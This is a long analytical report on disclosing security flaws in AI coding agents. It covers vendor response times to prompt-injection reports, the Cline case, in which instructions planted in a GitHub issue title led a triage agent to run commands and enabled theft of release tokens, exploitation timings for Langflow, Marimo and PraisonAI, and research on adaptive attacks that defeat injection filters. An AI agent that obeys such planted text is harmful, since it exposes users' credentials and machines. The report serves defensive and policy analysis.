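The fixes in the first five rows came before publication, so publication did not directly cause them, though the prospect of it may have helped. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, asked Rehberger to delay his post on Amazon Q, so it evidently knew that he intended to publish. But Anthropic and AWS finished in one to three weeks and Cursor had its fix ready in a week, all well inside the usual 90 days, so the deadline alone does not explain their speed. These vendors already had people who could read the report and change the product.

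Some fixes arrived shortly before publication. Cursor users had to wait for the next major version, which came out six days before Rehberger's post. The security company Tracebit found a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Tracebit's *Research takeaway* dates the fix to 25 July, three days before the agreed disclosure date. The timeline alone doesn't show whether that date prompted Google to finish or the two sides chose it because they expected the fix by then.

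The date of a fix can be ambiguous. BeyondTrust researchers reported a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent on 16 December 2025, according to the company's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* (2026). OpenAI issued an emergency fix a week later and made related repairs on 22 and 30 January. Its response time was therefore seven days if measured to the first fix, or more than six weeks if measured to the last.

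### Public notice after private fixes

Rehberger's posts had a clearer effect on what vendors told their users when they fixed flaws quickly. AWS fixed the Amazon Q flaw without an announcement and asked him to wait so that it could assign a CVE number. After about four weeks, it decided that the flaw did not qualify, saying that an attack "first requires system compromise". He found this reasoning unclear. The decision meant that users would get no official warning about a flaw that had let planted text run commands on their computers. Rehberger wrote that more than a million people had downloaded the extension and urged them to install the latest version.

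On 7 October, AWS published a security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which opens by acknowledging Rehberger's blog posts and names two of them. This is unusually direct evidence that the posts led AWS to tell customers about the problem. They did not prompt the fix, which AWS had made in July.

The public record of the Claude Code flaw followed a similar order. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June, but MITRE's CVE entry, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), shows that the CVE number was reserved on 12 August, the day after Rehberger's post, and that the entry appeared on 16 August. The delay probably mattered less than it did for Amazon Q because Claude Code updates itself, though users who had switched off automatic updates had more need of a notice.

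### Vendors that did not respond

Rehberger reported the OpenHands flaw to All-Hands AI in March through the project's security page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He followed up a week later and got no answer. On 30 March he opened a public ticket to complain about unread security reports, without describing the flaw, and somebody promised to look. He had hoped to present the flaw and its fix at a conference the next day, but left it out of his talk because there was no fix. He sent further messages in June and July, including one saying he would publish in August, and got no answer.

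All-Hands AI finally replied on the day Rehberger published the flaw, but the reply did not include a fix. Rehberger thought the timing might be a coincidence or the result of an email he had sent through another channel the day before. A day after publishing the first flaw, he published a second with almost the same history, in Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*.

Cognition and Windsurf each acknowledged Rehberger's reports within days and then stopped answering. Rehberger mentioned that Windsurf had recently lost its chief executive and other core staff, but did not say this was the reason. After three months he described the Windsurf flaws publicly but withheld the text of the attack, since users still had no fix. Divyanshu Divyanshu of the security company HiddenLayer had reported a separate finding to Windsurf. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records no response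 on 14 August or on 18 September, several weeks after Rehberger's posts, so public criticism had apparently not got Windsurf to answer security reports. HiddenLayer published its finding in October.

Willison suggested that vendors mostly left a flaw unfixed when fixing it would make the agent much less useful. This fits Devin, whose users want it to browse the web and run commands unattended. The fast fixes were often narrower. AWS, for instance, appears to have removed one command from the list that Amazon Q could run without asking.

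Difficulty does not explain every delay, though. One of the Windsurf flaws and the first OpenHands flaw let an attacker steal data by putting it in the address of an image that the agent displayed. A vendor can prevent this by refusing to load images from unknown websites, and Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot. All-Hands AI and Windsurf did not apply this known remedy for months, which suggests a shortage of staff or attention. Publicity might help if a company has engineers to reassign, but it can do little for one that is losing them.

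The table's nine rows are too few and too selective to yield a rate. They cover only some of the products in Rehberger's series, and he had no comparison group of similar flaws that he kept private. He also published the last four without a fix because the vendors had not produced one. Comparing them with the first five would repeat the mistake that Jones suspected in his raw curve, and could make it look as if publishing before a fix makes vendors slow.

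### Reports that nobody receives

A private report can speed up a repair only if it reaches someone with the authority to arrange one. Piao and colleagues surveyed 264 AI vendors and found that more than a third had no public channel for reports. Only 18%, or about 48 vendors, explicitly mentioned AI security. At many of the others, a researcher may find an address for reporting conventional bugs, but no indication that the people who read the reports will consider prompt injection their responsibility.

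These figures cover what vendors had written down, which may differ from how they behave. A company with no published channel might respond quickly to an email. OpenHands and Cline both had a channel for security reports, but nobody was sorting the reports, and Rehberger waited 35 days before opening a public ticket with Cline. Counting only the vendors without a channel could therefore understate how many cannot be reached.

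A vendor can also read a report and still not act on it. When Rehberger later told Anthropic that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal files from Claude users, the company first classified this as a "model safety issue" and not a security flaw, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Anthropic later acknowledged that such reports were in scope. Until a vendor accepts a report as in scope, its security engineers may have no task or deadline for fixing the problem.

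Coordinated disclosure depends on the vendor knowing that publication is coming. Under a fixed deadline, the researcher eventually publishes even if the vendor doesn't reply. But if nobody at the vendor has read the researcher's message, the deadline puts no pressure on the vendor and no one there works on a patch. Users remain exposed during the wait. The delay keeps attackers from reading about the flaw, but this helps users only until an attacker finds it independently.

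Publication may then be how the vendor's managers first learn of the flaw. It also informs users, who can partly protect themselves without the vendor's help, for example by making the agent ask for approval before it reads files. Paying customers can also ask the vendor about the flaw. Rehberger advised Windsurf's customers to contact their account managers because his own messages had gone unanswered since the spring.

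## What happened when the Cline flaw was published?

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. In 2025 the company left one of Rehberger's reports unanswered for months. In 2026 another researcher, Adnan Khan, reported a flaw in the way Cline's developers released their software. He published it after 39 days without a substantive reply, and eight days later somebody used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

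There is good evidence that the attack began almost two weeks before Khan's post. But *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, presents the post before the attack, which makes it look as though an attacker read the post and acted on it.

### From an issue title to the release credentials

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public message that reports a bug or requests a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent to sort incoming issues. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how it worked. The agent was Anthropic's Claude, running in GitHub Actions, a service that automates jobs such as testing and releasing software. Cline let any GitHub user trigger the agent, inserted the issue's title into its prompt and allowed it to run commands.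 A stranger could therefore put instructions in the title to make the agent run a program on the machine it was using.

That machine had no access to the tokens, or credentials, that Cline used to publish new versions. However, GitHub Actions keeps a cache of files that jobs reuse to save time, and the issue-sorting job shared this cache with the job that released a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy that job's tokens. These tokens gave access to npm, the package registry for Cline's command-line version, and to two stores for its editor extension. The attacker could use them to publish regular versions as well as nightly ones.

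Much of this was already public. Khan noted that the company Aikido Security had described the same unsafe configuration, and he had released a tool, Cacheract, that automates the cache tampering. Cline's mistake was not unusual. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes closely related weaknesses in example workflows that Google and GitHub had published for other developers.

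### From private report to unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He later contacted a Cline developer and the chief executive, and wrote to the security address again, but received only an automatic ticket number. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) confirms that the company did not address the report until Khan published it.

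| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 2 January | Khan tests the attack on a public copy of Cline's code |
| 28 January (UTC) | An unknown person tries the attack on Cline itself |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly builds fail in a suspicious way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
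| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen tokens still work, and he warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked every token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm with a stolen token |
| 17 February, by 11:30 a.m. | Cline releases a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as withdrawn and revokes the right token |

On 9 February Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explained that staff had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. After Khan passed on the anonymous warning, Cline audited its past releases, found nothing unauthorised and told him users did not need to do anything. The audit could show that nobody had yet misused a token, but not that the stolen tokens had stopped working.

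Cline may not have needed the exposed token. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs pointed out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026) that Cline had already adopted a safer way to publish on npm, using short-lived credentials, but had apparently not switched off the old method.

### Did the blog post cause the theft?

The security researcher Michael Bargury investigated the release with Raptor, a tool that uses an AI agent to gather evidence. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), he traced the attack to an issue in Cline's repository that had since disappeared, and recovered it from GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January (the evening of 27 January on the US east coast), then closed it about five minutes later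 and changed the title to "user error". Somebody had therefore attempted the attack 12 days before Khan's post. This is the best-supported part of the case, because the record has a timestamp and neither Khan nor Cline controls it.

Bargury concluded that the attacker had copied Khan's tests. Khan confirmed that his test copy of the repository had been public "until recently", so anyone could have read the tests he ran there on 2 January. Bargury's working log, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), gives this explanation only medium confidence because the evidence is circumstantial. But the January issue contained an instruction for the agent to install a helper program with the same invented name as in Khan's tests, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

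Khan's work therefore probably helped the attacker, but through test material he had left visible, not through his blog post. In effect, the flaw leaked during the embargo. Attackers who watched GitHub could learn the method, while Cline's users had no warning and Cline had not acted on the report.

The failed builds are separate evidence of an early attack. Khan recognised a trace that Cacheract leaves when its tampering goes wrong, although he could not tell whether the intruder had entered through the issue-sorting agent. The failures began on 31 January, the date of the last test issues Bargury found from the suspicious account. Bargury dated the theft of the tokens to the minute the first issue appeared, but an attacker using this route could not have obtained them until the nightly job ran the following night, at about 02:00 UTC.

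Somebody who first learned of the flaw from the post would also have struggled to steal the token. They would have had about 30 minutes to attack the issue-sorting agent, and the nightly job would then have had to load the altered files before Cline stopped its release jobs from using the cache that same day. The theft therefore almost certainly came before publication, even if Bargury has identified the wrong thief.

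His evidence about the thief's identity is much weaker. The claim that the January account also published the February release is marked low confidence in the working log, with no direct evidence connecting the two. The finished report presents the whole sequence with high confidence but adds no evidence for this connection. The thief could have given the token to somebody else. An earlier draft in the log rated it moderately likely that the January account belonged to Khan. Khan denied this, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces his statement that he tested only on a copy of Cline's repository.

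Bargury also believed that the attacker was a "bug hunter" demonstrating a flaw, partly because the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to New Relic, which he thought the software company had set up for researchers to attack. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418*, the repository looked more like a security training lab, and two of the three accounts that BoostSecurity Labs saw attacking it on 27 January have since been banned. Practising there does not show good intentions. The harmless February release fits Bargury's theory better, but whoever made it still installed software on strangers' computers without permission.

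The blog post may have affected when the thief used the token, since a thief who expected Cline to revoke the tokens had a reason to act soon. The anonymous email arrived a day after the post, so its sender had probably read the post, but nobody has established that the sender made the release. The token worked on 17 February only because Cline had failed to revoke it. Willison (2026) blamed Cline's failure to deal promptly with a private report.

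### What users lost

The unauthorised version contained the same Cline program as the previous release, plus only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate self-hosted agent that users had not asked for. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that people and automated systems downloaded this version about 4,000 times. His employer, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but it stayed up for about eight hours.

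The number of affected people was probably lower than 4,000, since build servers also download packages and one person can download a package several times. Plate reported 418,545 downloads of Cline's package over 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The unauthorised release therefore seems to have been downloaded about as often as the package normally is. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security staff saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

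Security companies disagreed about the danger to those users. Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access to a machine, because it runs in the background with broad permissions. Plate said the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. He rated the impact as low and saw no need for users to change their passwords or keys, but Snyk advised them to. Cline said that nobody had accessed user data. The known loss is therefore the unmeasured time users spent checking their machines and removing OpenClaw.

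An attacker with a stolen token for either of the extension stores could have done far more damage by sending malicious code to developers whose editors updated Cline automatically. That code could have read their passwords, access keys and source code. Cline says it successfully replaced the extension tokens on 9 February and that its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension. If the thief had all three tokens, as the attack route would have allowed, Khan's post ended a much greater danger than the one that remained on npm.

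### Three alternative histories

If Khan had stayed silent after 9 February, there is little reason to think Cline would have acted soon, since it had ignored his messages for 39 days and had not reacted to its own failing builds. The thief would have kept access to npm and probably to the extension stores, and other attackers could have used the same route. Khan would have waited until 15 February under CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline, or until 1 April under Project Zero's 90-day one, though both organisations shorten the wait for flaws that attackers are already using. The thief might never have used the tokens without the publicity, but users' safety would have depended entirely on that.

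If Khan had instead published a month earlier, on about 9 January, and Cline had reacted as quickly as it later did, Cline would have removed the vulnerable workflows before the attack on 28 January. Deleting the wrong token would then have mattered little, because nobody would have stolen the right one by this route. But if Cline had taken a full day, the nightly job would have run at least once, giving any reader of the post a chance to steal the tokens. Publishing then also looks better in hindsight than it could have looked to Khan at the time, because he would have given Cline only eight days' notice and there was no known sign of an attack.

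In the last alternative, which needs the fewest assumptions, Khan still publishes on 9 February, but Cline confirms that the exposed token no longer works. The release on 17 February then fails, because Cline's own investigation found that the attacker used that token. Even after the anonymous warning, Cline had almost a week to prevent the release.

The case is strong evidence that publication made this vendor act. Cline did nothing for 39 days, then removed the workflows within half an hour of publication, and it acknowledged that publication prompted the removal. The case also shows that a flaw is not necessarily safe from attackers before the researcher announces it. But one case cannot show how often vendors ignore private reports, or how often attackers find a flaw during an embargo. The small loss is also no guide to the next case, since the attacker chose a harmless program and could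 as easily have chosen a password stealer.

### What Cline changed

Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and said that any replacement could only read, not run commands. Its release jobs no longer use the shared cache. It now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials, and each version carries a cryptographic record of the source code and the job that produced it. Users can check for this record, which was missing from the unauthorised release.

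When Cline replaces a credential, staff must now test that the old one has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. This addresses the mistake that allowed the February release. Cline took longer to fix the original problem, which was that nobody dealt with Khan's report. Rizwan wrote on 24 February that Cline was still setting up a formal process for security reports, with target response times and active monitoring of both the security inbox and GitHub's private channel.

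## How fast do attackers act, and would they have found the flaw anyway?

The thief in the Cline case stole the release credentials before anyone published the flaw. In three other cases from 2026, the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw came less than a day after the advisory. Those cases involved Langflow, PraisonAI and Marimo, which are open-source tools that people run on their own machines. Langflow lets users build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen, and PraisonAI coordinates several agents on one task. Marimo is a programming notebook for data analysis, not an agent, but it often holds the same kinds of passwords and access keys as agent tools do. Each flaw was an ordinary bug that let strangers use part of the program without logging in.

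Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, timed the attack attempts on Langflow (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026), Marimo (Sysdig, *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, 2026) and PraisonAI (Clark, *CVE-2026-44338*, 2026). Clark is Sysdig's director of threat research.

| Software | Advisory on GitHub (UTC) | First recorded attempt (UTC) | Gap | What the first visitor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | About 20 hours | Ran a harmless command to confirm that the attack worked |
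| Marimo | 8 April, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 hours 41 minutes | Ran a similar test, then came back and copied fake passwords |
| PraisonAI | 11 May, 13:56 | 11 May, 17:40 | 3 hours 44 minutes | Listed the agents but did not start them |

Few administrators could have reacted in time. The Marimo advisory appeared at 5:50 p.m. New York time, and the attack came at 3:31 the next morning.

### What the timings measure

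These records cover visits to decoys, so they don't measure how many victims there were. Sysdig set up decoys running Langflow and Marimo within hours of each advisory. Six internet addresses attacked the Langflow decoys over 48 hours, but Sysdig thought four probably belonged to one operator and two to another. Of the 126 addresses that approached the Marimo decoys, only one used the flaw. The three cases may therefore involve as few as four attackers.

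Some of the visitors might have been researchers checking how many machines were exposed. Clark told SC Media that the Langflow visitors were attackers because they had tried to download further malicious software. His reasoning is convincing for the later visitors, one of whom was copying passwords about 25 hours after the advisory. The visitors from the first four addresses only ran a test command, which a researcher might also do.

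The PraisonAI figure depends on which publication date it is counted from. According to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, the US National Vulnerability Database had published the flaw on 8 May, about 75 hours before the first attempt. That attempt was one of roughly 70 requests that an automated scanner sent in under a minute, many of them aimed at other software. The scanner identified itself as a CVE detector and requested PraisonAI's version number, so it was probably looking for this flaw. But Clark does not report whether the scanner had sent the same requests before 11 May, which would show whether the advisory had prompted them.

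Sysdig also has a commercial reason to publicise fast attacks, and little reason to write about a flaw that nobody exploits for a month. It cites broader figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project covering more than 83,000 CVEs, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to only hours in 2024. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, part of this fall is an artefact, because attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018 but only about two to exploit one from 2024. The data would not yet include the slowest cases from 2024.

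CISA's list of exploited flaws suggests a slower pace of attack. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list fell from 8.5 days to five in a year, according to the security company Rapid7, cited in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). But attacks may begin well before CISA learns of them and lists the flaw. CISA listed the Langflow flaw a week after Sysdig's first sighting. It listed the Marimo flaw on 23 April, two weeks after the first sighting, according to GCVE, another public database of flaws.

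### Nobody withheld the exploit code

The advisory for the Langflow flaw contained a working proof of concept before the first attack. The copy in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) was last modified at 20:16 UTC on 17 March, almost 20 hours before the first attempt, and includes step-by-step instructions, code and test results. Sysdig said that no public proof of concept existed at the time and that attackers had worked from the advisory's description. The first claim holds only for separate code repositories on GitHub, so the case does not suggest that withholding exploit code is pointless.

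The Marimo advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026), and the PraisonAI advisory also included short attack programs from the beginning. The three cases show how quickly attackers can act when an advisory contains everything they need, but not how quickly they would have acted without the code.

Withholding the code would probably have given users little extra time in these cases. The Langflow and Marimo advisories named the faulty part of each program and explained that it did not check who was calling it. Aviral Srivastava, who discovered the Langflow flaw, told The Hacker News that exploiting it was "extremely easy" and took a single web request. Both programs are open source, so an attacker could also have compared the source code before and after the fix.

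Attack code can take longer to appear when a flaw is more complicated. After H.D. Moore published a harmless demonstration of the WebViewFolderIcon crash in 2006, about ten weeks passed before others published code that could take over a machine. Code is worth withholding when it would save an attacker days or weeks of work, but many flaws in agent tools take less work than that to exploit.

Sysdig also suggested that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working attacks. Clark wrote that AI lets attackers identify a flaw from its patch and build a working attack within minutes. These cases are weak evidence that AI is speeding up attacks, though it may well be. An attacker who already has a proof of concept does not need AI to write one, and Sysdig judged that the Marimo intruder explored the decoy by hand.

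### Which Langflow version contained the fix?

Srivastava reported the Langflow flaw on 26 February, and the advisory followed 19 days later. It listed every version up to 1.8.1 as affected. The release notes for the next version, 1.8.2, mentioned a fix, and both the National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's database listed that version as safe, but the maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

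In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, settled the disagreement by testing. They could not find the fix in the code of version 1.8.2, so they ran a public proof of concept against it. The attack still worked with both ways of installing Langflow. The maintainers then confirmed that 1.9.0 was the first fixed version and quickly corrected GitHub's database.

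On 26 March, nine days after the advisory, Langflow 1.9.0 was still available only as a nightly build, an automatically produced test version. Users had just asked for a packaged copy of 1.8.2 because they thought it would protect them. CISA had given federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fixes, although no stable release yet contained one. The advisory had in effect disclosed the flaw before a usable fix was available, even though the researcher had first reported it privately. Users could protect themselves only by installing the test version, restricting access to Langflow or switching off its public workflows.

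OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another flaw in the same Langflow feature, which again let a public workflow run a stranger's code. The developers fixed it in version 1.9.2. It may be a separate mistake in the same part of the program or a gap left by the first repair. Either way, users who stopped updating at 1.9.0 remained exposed.

The Marimo advisory also understated who was at risk. It listed versions up to 0.20.4, but marimo's own notice, *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass*, extends the range to 0.22.5. A user running 0.22 could have read the advisory and wrongly concluded that they were unaffected.

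### Do attacks increase after disclosure?

Three older studies measured attacks across many flaws, which gives a better basis for generalising than three fast cases. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, 2006) used honeypot records from the early 2000s to compare attacks on flaws that were still secret, public but unpatched, or public with a patch available. The study matched old attack records to flaws that became public later, so it could also count attacks that nobody had recognised at the time.

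On average, flaws with patches attracted the most attacks, but this doesn't show that patches are harmful, because flaws that have been public for longer are also more likely to have a patch. In an analysis that accounted for the passage of time, attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped, presumably because attackers had studied the patch, and then gradually declined.

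Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until the flaws were published. Some attackers evidently knew about the flaws and were telling each other, so users were not safe before publication.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied the same change on real computers in *Before We Knew It* (2012), using records of files on 11 million Windows machines running Symantec's security software. For each flaw, they identified malicious files that exploited it and looked for the earliest date when any of them appeared. This is how they found the 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure.

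Secrecy had kept most of those early attacks to very few machines. Attacks surged after disclosure, as many more criminals adopted methods that a few had used selectively. The study may have missed many quiet attacks, because it could detect only those that left a recognisable file on a machine with Symantec's software.

Neither study isolates the effect of publishing more detail. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) comes closer. It uses intrusion alerts from companies' networks to compare flaws made public through full disclosure with those made public through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the companies. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were appearing and security staff were busy.

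Full disclosure made attacks come earlier but did not change their total volume. Earlier attacks can do more damage because fewer users have installed the fix. Suppose 100 attacks each hit a randomly chosen installation, and 10% of installations are patched in the first week and 80% in the tenth. About 90 attacks would succeed if they all came in the first week, but only about 20 if they all came in the tenth.

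Selection could bias this comparison, as in the studies of patching speed. Researchers may disclose everything when a vendor is neglectful, and that vendor's customers may be easy targets anyway. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that detailed early publication harms users.

### Attacks that came before publication

If attackers were already using a flaw before it was published, publication cannot have caused the first attack. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, identified 768 flaws that were first publicly reported as exploited in 2024. It found evidence that 23.6% of them were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. The share for 2025 was about 29%.

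Publication may still have caused some of the attacks counted in these shares. An attack on the same day may have followed the announcement by a few hours. More importantly, a CVE entry is often not the first public notice. The Marimo flaw's advisory was public on 8 April, but the National Vulnerability Database did not publish the CVE entry until 18:17 UTC on 9 April, nearly 11 hours after the first recorded attack. By VulnCheck's measure, attackers used this flaw on or before publication day, although they could already have learned how from the advisory.

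Publishing a flaw can do harm even when attackers are already exploiting it, since attacks on the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş studied surged after disclosure. The number of later victims that attackers would have reached without publication depends partly on how many other attackers would have found the flaw independently.

### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) compares what happens when a well-meaning researcher finds and discloses a flaw with what happens when only an attacker might find it. After disclosure, attackers exploit the flaw against some users who are slow to patch. If no researcher looks for the flaw, users are harmed only if an attacker finds it, but that attacker can then use it secretly for some time before the public learns of it.

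A simplified version of his comparison uses three quantities. Let C be the losses after a flaw becomes public, S the losses from secret attacks before that, and r the chance that an attacker eventually finds the flaw. Finding and publishing it costs users C, while leaving it alone costs them r × (S + C) on average. Publishing is therefore better only if

r > C / (S + C)

If public attacks would cost users $100,000 and secret attacks $25,000, searching for the flaw is worthwhile only if the chance of an attacker finding it exceeds 80%. If secret attacks would cost $300,000, the chance need only exceed 25%. The cost of public attacks also depends on how quickly users update. For a hosted agent that the vendor repairs before publication, that cost is close to zero, so even a small chance that an attacker would find the flaw makes the search worthwhile. For a self-hosted agent whose users update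 slowly, it may be large.

Rescorla thought the chance of rediscovery might be low because software contains so many flaws. If researchers were using up the supply, they should find fewer flaws as a program ages. He found no clear sign of such a decline in historical records for several programs, so he doubted that finding flaws was making software much safer.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) found more encouraging results in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD. Reports of flaws in its original code became significantly less frequent over seven and a half years. However, OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful about security, and many AI agents change so quickly that new flaws may replace the ones researchers remove. The comparison also leaves out the lessons other developers learn from a published flaw and the pressure publication puts on vendors.

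### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 directly estimated how often someone else finds the same secret flaw, and their figures were very different. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used data on more than 200 secret flaws and the attack code for them. Within a year, about 5.7% of the flaws had become public because someone else discovered them. The average flaw stayed secret for almost seven years.

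Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports of flaws in the records of browsers, Android and other software. In *Taking Stock*, they estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are independently rediscovered within a year. For Android, about 20% were rediscovered within 90 days.

The samples explain much of the difference. The RAND flaws came from a group that wanted long-lasting attack tools, so it had good reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied popular products where many researchers were looking for flaws and could earn rewards for reporting them. Both methods miss attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody, but they also count honest researchers as rediscoverers, even though those researchers don't endanger users.

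For someone deciding whether to look for a flaw at all, the relevant chance of rediscovery is the one over the software's whole remaining life. If that chance stayed at 20% a year, it would reach about 67% over five years, while RAND's 5.7% would grow to about 25%. By Rescorla's comparison, disclosure would be worthwhile at the higher rate if the expected losses from secret attacks were at least half as large as those from public ones. At the lower rate, they would have to be about three times as large.

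A flaw is less likely to be rediscovered during a 90-day embargo than over a full year. At constant yearly rates of 5.7% and 20%, the chance within 90 days is about 1.4% and 5.4%, respectively. But the Android result shows that these estimates can be far too low, because rediscoveries cluster. Researchers often examine the same new feature at the same time or use the same tool.

The agent tools in this section seem prone to such clustering. In May 2025, CISA had listed an earlier Langflow flaw as exploited. Srivastava's flaw reached the same code-running function by another route, so attackers who had studied the first flaw had about ten months to look for the second. PraisonAI's old server had answered without a password in many previous versions, which a scanner could have detected. It is therefore plausible that attackers would have found both flaws without the advisories. But the Langflow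 honeypots went up only after publication, so they cannot show whether any attacker had found that flaw earlier.

### AI makes rediscovery easier

The estimates from 2017 predate language models that can search code for flaws. In 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could rediscover a flaw he had found in Linux's file-sharing code. Given the relevant code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. In a further test with more code, it also reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about.

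An 8% success rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker when attempts are cheap. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have about an 81% chance of finding the flaw at least once. This figure exaggerates what an attacker could have done, because Heelan knew where the flaw was and chose the relevant code, and the model's false reports outnumbered its correct ones. But models have improved greatly since then, and many people can now give the same model the same public code.

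In July 2025, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The developers fixed it before they attacked. If it becomes common for defenders and attackers to find the same flaws, a long embargo will protect users less than the older figures suggest. A quiet fix will also protect them less, because the models that find flaws can help attackers work out what a patch repairs.

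Duplicate reports from honest researchers can also take up a maintainer's time without making users safer, because the maintainer has to read every report but has only one flaw to fix. However, the number of duplicates indicates how easy the flaw is to find, and so how likely it is to stay secret.

### The dispute over exploit code

Supporters of publishing exploit code argue that defenders need it to test their protection. In the Langflow case, a strong example, two databases and the release notes all listed version 1.8.2 as safe, but Engelberg and Ouzan showed that it was vulnerable by running a public proof of concept. An advisory with only version numbers would have left users relying on false information. Companies can also use exploit code to find forgotten installations and, as the Kenna and Cyentia researchers noted, antivirus companies can use it to write signatures.

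The counterargument is that attackers can use the same code, and usually sooner. Sysdig put the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days, while the first Langflow attack came in 20 hours. The attackers' first requests appeared to come from nuclei, an open-source scanner that defenders use to check their own systems. It was using a privately written template, or set of instructions, to test for the Langflow flaw. Attackers could have used a template written for defence just as well to find victims.

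Publishing a test that detects a flaw without exploiting it can sometimes satisfy both sides. This is difficult with Marimo, because the simplest test is to check whether the program opens a command line for a stranger, which is already most of the attack. For flaws that take skill to exploit, a harmless test can reveal much less about how to attack them.

Researchers can also share the code privately with the vendor, a few independent testers and the companies that write detection rules, then publish it after most users have updated. JFrog's test required only somebody outside the project with the code, skill and time to check the repair. But a private group can leak the code, and it may leave out small companies and volunteer developers who would also benefit from testing their systems. Delaying publication helps most when a working fix exists and users are installing it. Eight days after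 the Langflow advisory, users were still asking for a version that did not work.

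## Should prompt injection be disclosed like a software bug?

In coordinated disclosure, researchers withhold details of a flaw from the public while the vendor prepares a fix. Users who had installed the repaired version of Marimo were safe from the attack code in its advisory. Prompt injection can rarely be fixed so completely. A vendor can train its model to ignore the planted text that a researcher reported, or add that text to a filter, but an attacker can reword it. If the new wording works, users have gained little from the delay.

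Rewording works partly because models are poor at identifying the source of a text. Developers tag each part of a model's input to distinguish their own instructions from the user's message. Willison describes experiments in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models relied more on a text's style than on its tag. When they rewrote attack texts to look less like a model's own reasoning, without changing the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity to style by trying new wordings until one works.

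*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed a text, observed how the defended model reacted, revised the text and tried again. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting around a model's safety rules. The original papers for most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after tests with a fixed list of known attacks. Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For one model trained to resist earlier attacks, the success rate was 96%, compared with only 2% for the texts on a standard list.

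These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which a criminal emailing a stranger could not, so the results don't show how often real attacks succeed. They are still evidence that blocking known attack texts gives little protection against someone determined to find a new one, although filters do stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Bargury's comparison with malware

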